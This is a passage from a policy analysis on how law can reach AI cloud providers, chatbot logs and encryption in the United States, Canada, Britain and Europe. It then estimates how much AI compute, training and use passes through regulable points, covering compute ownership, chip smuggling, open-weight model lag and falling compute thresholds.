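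Neither ruling overturned the bank and telephone cases. The Court treated location records differently because they reveal so much and because people create them just by using their phones. A cloud invoice reveals far less, so Lu's conclusion probably still holds. But the provider has rights too. In 2015 the Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The rule was invalid because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they faced a penalty. A law on cloud records should allow such a review.

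A state demand for very detailed usage records could be harder to defend. Heim and colleagues cited software that could often identify the type of model from a machine's behaviour. If the state demanded second-by-second readings to do this, a customer could cite a 2001 ruling that police searched a home when they measured the heat coming from it. That ruling relied on the special privacy of the home, which a data centre doesn't have, but a monthly total of processor hours would still be safer to demand.

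### Code, data and weights

Lu argues that customers can reasonably expect privacy in data they encrypt, as they can in the contents of a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had argued the opposite in 2001, comparing encryption to writing a letter in a foreign language, which doesn't bar the police from trying to read it. *Chatrie* makes this dispute less important because the Court didn't require the user to encrypt anything. It compared location logs to emails and documents that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them.

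A lower court could limit *Chatrie* to phone users, because renting thousands of processors is not an ordinary part of daily life. But Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote, would ask whether the records are the person's property, and a developer's weights and training data would seem to qualify. The government would then probably need a warrant to read them.

Ordinary search warrants work well for investigating a suspected crime, because police can show a judge why they expect to find evidence, but badly for routine checks on developers whom nobody suspects. In 1967 the Supreme Court allowed a different kind of warrant for housing inspections, under which inspectors need only show that they are following a reasonable general plan. An AI regulator could ask Congress for the power to seek similar warrants. It would have more trouble getting permission to inspect without any warrant,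 because the Court has allowed this for only a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales.

### When a provider searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as a government agent and could exclude evidence it found without a warrant.

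Lu's closest precedents concern child abuse images. Federal law makes online companies report the images they find but doesn't make them look for any. Several appeals courts have therefore treated voluntary scanning as a private search, and one court did so based on Facebook's bare statement that it had a business reason to scan. Lu considers the 2024 cloud proposal similar because it would have required providers to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them. A duty to inspect training data would be riskier because there is no public sign that the big cloud companies inspect it for their own purposes.

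Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that automatic monitoring software has flagged but no employee has viewed. A cloud company could have staff examine every flagged training run first, but the more they investigate, the harder it is to argue that they are just protecting the company's business.

The provider could instead ask customers to consent in its terms of service. Some courts have held that such terms remove a user's privacy rights, but the Sixth Circuit held in 2010 that an email provider's right to look at messages did not remove them. According to Lu, the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers in control of their data and include no notice of monitoring for the police. Congress could make every provider add a consent clause, but a court might doubt that customers had agreed freely to a term they couldn't avoid.

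### Can the state order a company to write decryption tools?

The First Amendment also limits laws that force people to speak. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose plain business facts, such as a customer's name or the date of a training run. If a law required a provider to report whether a customer's model could help hackers, the provider would have to give an opinion, and Lu expects courts to examine that requirement more strictly. This is a good reason to base reporting duties on quantities of computing.

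Lu's most ambitious argument is that an order to write a decryption tool would probably be unconstitutional. Courts have treated some computer code as speech since the 1990s, and cloud companies publicly promise privacy, so an order to write the tool would force the companies to express a view they reject. The order would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a general mandate would fail that test because it would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous models, while determined developers could encrypt their data themselves.

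The claim that such an order compels speech is the weakest part of the analysis. The early cases involved academics who wanted to publish encryption code, whereas a decryption tool inside a data centre communicates nothing to the public. CALEA has required carriers to build wiretap functions for three decades, and no court has struck it down as compelled speech. Apple raised the same argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked the phone another way before the courts settled the question. Even if a court rejected the speech claim, Lu's points about breadth and evasion would still be good reasons for Congress not to pass such a mandate.

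### What confidential computing keeps from the provider

With ordinary cloud encryption, the provider often holds the keys, so a court can order it to decrypt a customer's files. Confidential computing can prevent the provider from doing so. The processor encrypts everything in a protected area of memory. Before sending any data, the customer's system requires proof from the processor of which software it is running. If the software matches an approved version, the customer releases a key that works only inside the protected area. If the provider had altered the software to copy the data, the check would fail and the customer's system would withhold the key.

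A warrant served on the provider would then produce account records, processor hours, traffic volumes and encrypted files. Investigators would have to get the rest from the customer. An American company can't withhold its records by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination, which protects only individuals. But that rule won't help with a foreign group that rents through a front company, the kind of customer officials would most want to examine.

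### What a warrant for chat logs can reach

American police need a wiretap order to read a conversation as it happens, and to get one they must explain why ordinary methods won't work. They seldom need one for a chatbot, because the company usually stores the conversation and the police can get it later with a search warrant. CALEA probably doesn't require a chatbot company to build a way for police to read conversations live, because the law exempts information services.

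The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs access to stored AI conversations. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the act protects both a user's prompts and the model's answers as the contents of communications, so police need a warrant to get them. Police can get a subscriber's name and internet address with a subpoena, which usually doesn't need a judge's approval. OpenAI's policy is to release content only for a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is vaguer and also mentions subpoenas, although the FBI used a warrant to get one suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

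The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether the Constitution itself protects chatbot histories. *Chatrie* came the following month, and its comparison with emails and documents strongly favours users. A conversation about an illness or a marriage can reveal more about someone than two hours of their movements. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the decision "will send seismic waves through our Fourth Amendment doctrine", CyberScoop reported. He may be right, and chat logs are an obvious place for lower courts to apply the decision next.

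A warrant requirement still lets investigators use chat logs. Prosecutors in the 2025 Palisades fire case in Los Angeles cited the defendant's ChatGPT exchanges about fire, including a question about blame for a fire started by a cigarette. Such evidence can help show what a suspect knew or intended. Police can already search diaries and letters with a warrant, so it would be odd to exempt chatbots completely. The privacy concern is that a chatbot may hold years of someone's questions and confessions in one place, including much that the person would never have written down before.

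### Finding a user from a prompt

Investigators can also start with a prompt and ask an AI company who wrote it. In September 2025, federal agents were trying to identify a suspect in a child exploitation case. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The agents got a warrant that required OpenAI to find the account and hand over its user's name, internet addresses and session histories for that April.

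This was a reasonable use of a reverse warrant, which authorizes a search that starts without a known suspect. According to Stanford CIS (2025), the warrant looked properly limited to one user. But Pfefferkorn notes that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered a similar one. A warrant for everyone who asked about a certain poison in March would include novelists, worried parents and chemistry students.

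The use of reverse warrants can also grow quickly. In 2018 Google received 982 warrants seeking to identify phones near a crime scene, and in 2020 it received more than 11,000. In 2025 it moved the location logs to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. AI companies could similarly limit what they can hand over by deleting conversations sooner or encrypting them with keys that only users hold.

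*Chatrie* left open whether the warrant was valid. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have held it invalid, at least for its later stages, because the police chose whose records to examine further without returning to the magistrate. A reverse warrant for prompts would be safer if it quoted a long, distinctive prompt, covered a short period and required a judge's approval before the company revealed any names.

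Private litigants can also seek chat logs. In the copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers about 20 million conversations, according to Notebookcheck's *Court ruling against OpenAI*. A Manhattan federal judge held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Claude, Best Lawyers reported. The judge also declined to protect them as preparation for a lawsuit. A New York state judge later blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records on that ground (The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026)), so it is unsettled when this protection covers conversations with a chatbot.

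### Should AI companies report users to the police?

American law lets a company disclose a conversation without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury. Companies must report child abuse images, but no general federal law requires them to report threats of violence. A lawsuit in California alleges that OpenAI should have alerted the police to warning signs in a user's conversations (NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026)).

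The debate is most advanced in Canada. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's account in June 2025 for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", but didn't tell the police because it saw no imminent threat (Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*). Later in February 2026, OpenAI said it would have sent the messages to the police under its revised rules (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026)).

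British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national reporting threshold. The law professor Emily Laidlaw agreed that Canada should consider a reporting rule, but said it was "really hard to write this appropriately" (Joannou, 2026). *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes making companies report clear threats and sending borderline cases to independent experts. It concedes that a reporting law might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where an imminent threat was not necessarily clear.

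CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* argues that a company usually lacks the context to interpret what it reads. In Tumbler Ridge, the police, not OpenAI, knew about the killer's mental-health crises and the guns in the home. But this also supports reporting, because OpenAI's information might have meant much more to officers who already knew those facts.

The number of reports is a more serious problem. ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users, so if OpenAI reported one in every 100,000 each week, police around the world would receive more than 8,000 weekly reports. Most would probably be about people who would never hurt anyone. Some users in distress might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought it could lead to a police visit.

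Bill C-34, which Canada's government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026)). Companies would also have to describe any protocols they have for alerting the police and disclose how often they use them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. A new commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

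The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and report more users. The bill does create that incentive, though the commission could weaken it by setting a high threshold in its guidance. Canada's constitution may also limit what the police can receive. Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects. In 2024, Canada's Supreme Court held that police need a judge's approval even to obtain an internet address, which American courts generally don't require.

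The disclosure duty is a sensible start, because the public knows little about how many users AI companies report or how often the reports help. A law that went further should cover only specific, credible threats that a company has already found. In the United States, a duty to search every conversation could turn the company into a government agent, for the same reason that a duty to search training data could.

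### The British order to Apple

Britain has tried to make a company keep the ability to read encrypted data. In January 2025, the government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that stores the keys only on the user's devices. The order, made under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, reportedly covered users worldwide. The Act lets ministers require communications companies to be able to remove encryption they have applied.

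Apple withdrew the feature in Britain the following month and challenged the order. In April, the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported a new order limited to British users.

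The government argues that such an order creates only the ability to read the data. Officials still need a warrant to read any particular person's backup, and without the order a warrant against a terrorist or child abuser might yield nothing. Apple replies that it can't build access for the police that criminals could never use, and breaches of wiretap systems support this claim. Apple avoided building the access by withdrawing the feature, but this left British users with less protection. If Britain gave a similar order to a cloud company, the company might stop offering confidential computing there, and customers who needed it would rent processors abroad.

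### European limits on decryption and bulk records

Russia's security service demanded that Telegram help decrypt the messages of several users suspected of terrorism, which Telegram said it couldn't do without weakening encryption for everyone. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that criminals use encryption too, but held that weakening it for all users was disproportionate and violated the right to private life. Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights, but Britain and every EU country still belong to it. The judgment would be a serious obstacle there to a law that made cloud companies defeat confidential computing for all customers.

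In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made carriers keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months. In 2016 it barred national laws that required general retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. It later allowed general retention for limited periods in response to serious threats to national security, and retention of records about selected people or places. In 2024 it let governments require general retention of internet addresses to fight even minor crime, if companies store them so that nobody can combine them with other data to build a detailed profile.

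These rulings concern communications companies and don't settle how the law applies to AI. But if a state can't normally make carriers record whom everyone calls, it would struggle to justify making chatbot companies keep what everyone writes. Requiring records of the few customers who rent thousands of processors would be much easier to defend.

### Which duties are legally safest?

| Duty | United States | Europe |
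|---|---|---|
| Report very large customers' identities and processor hours | Probably lawful, with a chance to contest demands | Probably lawful if limited to large customers |
| Hand over one user's stored conversations under a specific warrant | Lawful | Lawful with independent approval |
| Report a specific threat the company has already found | Probably lawful | Probably lawful if the duty is narrow |
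| Search all customers' data or conversations for the state | Doubtful without warrants | Very doubtful |
| Keep everyone's conversations in case police need them | Untested | Very doubtful |
| Weaken encryption for all customers | Unsettled | Probably unlawful |

Lu acknowledges that the information easiest to demand is often the least useful for judging danger. Processor hours, for example, can't show whether a model helps design vaccines or viruses. But a legislature could use these figures to decide which developers to inspect, and then require those developers to provide test results or open their work to inspectors under a warrant. The cloud company would report only what it already knows and wouldn't need a way to decrypt its customers' data.

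## How much AI activity passes through a point that a rule can reach?

A rule about clouds or chips affects only the AI work that depends on a regulated company or site. Training the largest models, adapting existing ones and running them need very different amounts of computing power, so a rule might cover nearly every large training run but hardly any adaptation.

### Who owns the processors?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research institute Epoch AI. These figures convert chips into H100 equivalents based on each chip's top speed, ignoring memory and networking, which matter a lot in practice. Epoch AI also can't fully identify the owners of a significant minority of the chips.

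Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which are unusually informative because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

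A 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues found more cloud regions with AI chips in China (27) than in the United States (22), but the Chinese regions mostly offered a chip from 2017. Even so, an ordinary American law could cover most of the world's AI hardware, while most other governments have very little of it on their territory.

### Training the largest models

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The estimates use the developers' electricity disclosures where these exist, and otherwise draw on financial filings, outside analysts and Epoch AI's own study of data centres.

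| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mainly its parent's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mainly its parent's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mainly its parent's |

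OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 48 per cent of these developers' compute. A duty that applied only when a cloud company served an outside customer would therefore miss roughly half of the total. Covering internal use, as Heim and colleagues propose, would close most of that gap. Capacity can also shift between internal use and outside customers. SpaceX, for example, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

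These figures combine training, research and serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments, not final training runs. If 2025 was similar, a rule that counted only final runs would have covered less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute that year.

The five developers used about 6 million H100 equivalents, or 30 per cent of the roughly 20 million that chip makers had sold since 2022. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow, but most AI compute is still outside these five companies. The 10^26-operation run described earlier, on 20,000 H100s, would use about one in 700 of the processors outside the five, so it would not show up in national totals.

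Developers can also spread a training run across many sites, which is called decentralised training. The machines at each site work separately for a while, then exchange compressed summaries of their changes to the model. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way across three continents. It used about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A much larger run would still need at least as many chips as it would at one site, but dozens of ordinary customers could buy or rent them instead of one conspicuous customer.

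### Adapting and running models

Adaptation is much harder to cover. The earlier example of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours, or 39 days on 750 H100s, roughly the number at which November's export rule begins to apply. Many adaptations are far smaller, and hobbyists make image models of particular people on home computers. There seems to be no good estimate of how much adaptation happens on rented machines. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary cloud customers would miss nearly all adaptation.

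A closed model runs only on machines that its developer or a cloud partner controls, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Closed models probably account for most everyday AI use, given how many people use ChatGPT. Many people also use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could refuse requests or close accounts in the same way.

But AI can also run on a person's own computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on one consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. It based this on several tests of knowledge and reasoning and on users' ratings, so the finding may not hold for long, complicated tasks.

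The largest open-weight models won't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Stored at four bits each, the parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 18 of them. Three standard eight-chip servers would be enough, and would cost $48 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. A customer renting that little would fall below every proposed reporting threshold for large training runs.

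### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about four months to ten, depending on the test. On Epoch AI's general index of capability, the gap averaged four months between January and May 2026. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months.

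*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. All these comparisons leave out any stronger models that developers haven't released.

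Even the longer estimate is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can't recall the copies, so a rule on large training runs has to work before release. That is difficult if the developer is in another country, as many of the leading open-weight developers are.

### What happens to a fixed compute threshold?

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) calculates from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games that the cost of getting a given score from AI has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In one example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, which is far faster than the average.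 Costs fell more slowly in earlier research cited by *The Price of Progress* (2025), by about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and only threefold on another.

The table applies two rates to a capability that costs $100 million today. The slower one is an assumption, for comparison.

| | Now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling 13-fold a year | $100 million | $7.7 million | $0.6 million | $46,000 |
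| Falling threefold a year | $100 million | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |

Roodman measured the cost of running models, and the cost of training them may fall more slowly. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it for longer, which moves some of the cost into training. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that recent open-weight models used 20 times more training data per parameter than a well-known 2022 formula for efficient training recommends. Developers may also train cheaper models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, but somebody must first pay to build the stronger model. Developers also have to pay for experiments and staff.

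A compute threshold is set in operations, not dollars. Cheaper chips lower the cost of a training run but not the number of operations, so the operations needed for a given capability probably fall more slowly than the cost. If they fall threefold a year, a legislature would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 operations to about 10^25 after two years to keep covering the same capability. If they fall 13-fold a year, it would have to lower the threshold to about 6 × 10^23. A training run of that size would cost around $800,000 at the prices used earlier, so the rule would cover many ordinary businesses.

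There are already signs of this problem. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train, five times SB 53's threshold. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than seven months later, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. It took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, 86 times fewer than Grok 4 and well below the threshold. Epoch AI calls the Grok figure speculative, and Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than both models with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, though that figure is also speculative. But if these estimates are roughly right, the threshold separates models more by how their developers trained them than by what they can do.

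### Smuggled chips and foreign clouds

Export controls are the largest current attempt to enforce an AI policy through hardware, so the amount of hardware smuggled past them gives some idea of how much a determined buyer can get. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

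Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two sets of simulations. For the first, it added up the diversion alleged in indictments and press reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then reduced that total to account for doubtful allegations and scaled it up on the assumption that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells, allowed for buyers who bypass dealers, and got 700,000.

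The assumed detection rate is mostly a guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Similar results from other researchers provide only limited reassurance, because Epoch AI's dealer method follows an earlier study by the think tank CNAS (2025). CNAS called its own data from online marketplaces patchy and probably unreliable.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since countries' trade records often disagree, but it fits the higher estimates better than it fits small traders carrying chips in suitcases. Two alleged schemes, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company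 Megaspeed, account for about 90 per cent of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. If that is typical, inspecting a few very large buyers would achieve more than pursuing small dealers. But big cases attract more reporters and prosecutors, so the list may exaggerate their share.

Chinese companies have also rented a great deal of compute abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source of China's supply.

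| Source | Median estimate, H100 equivalents | 90% range | When an American rule can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Before the sale |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Before the chips disappear |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Indirectly, through foreign memory and equipment |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Throughout the rental |

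The rental figure is the least certain. ChinaTalk added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. It asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated at least 670,000 from press reports and at most 9 million, which is everything she thought was available to rent. She considered the lower figure more likely. In one large deal, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Japan (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

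Chinese companies appear able to use rented compute abroad for large training runs. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible because of the delay over long distances, but the chips that train a model together can all be in one foreign data centre.

Tencent's deal is about 50 times the size at which the November export rule now requires a licence, so that rule could cover much of the rented compute. But IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate's version of the bill of that name leaves a gap, because it covers customers who rent bare machines but not those who train a model on a platform the cloud company manages.

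### Would AI users leave as callers did?

Suspects who switched from phone calls to encrypted apps lost almost nothing, because the apps were free and at least as good. Someone who switches from a leading closed model to an open-weight one gets a model that is several months behind and has to find hardware or a host to run it, so ordinary users have less reason to switch. But an encrypted app still leaves traces with the carrier, while someone who runs a downloaded model at home may leave no record of it with any company.

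Training the largest models has no equivalent of a free app, and some evidence suggests that it will stay in large, visible facilities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. It projected that the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. OpenAI's entire computing fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

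Outsiders can study such sites even in China. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A secret project to match the leading American models would therefore be difficult to supply with enough chips and to hide.

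Whether this is enough depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, a defender with a better model can find and fix flaws before an attacker with an older one exploits them, so a six-month lead helps if people install the fixes promptly, which they often don't. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after a better model appeared. If open-weight models reach that level a few months after closed ones, controls on the largest data centres would provide only those months to prepare, unless the controls also stopped developers from releasing the weights.
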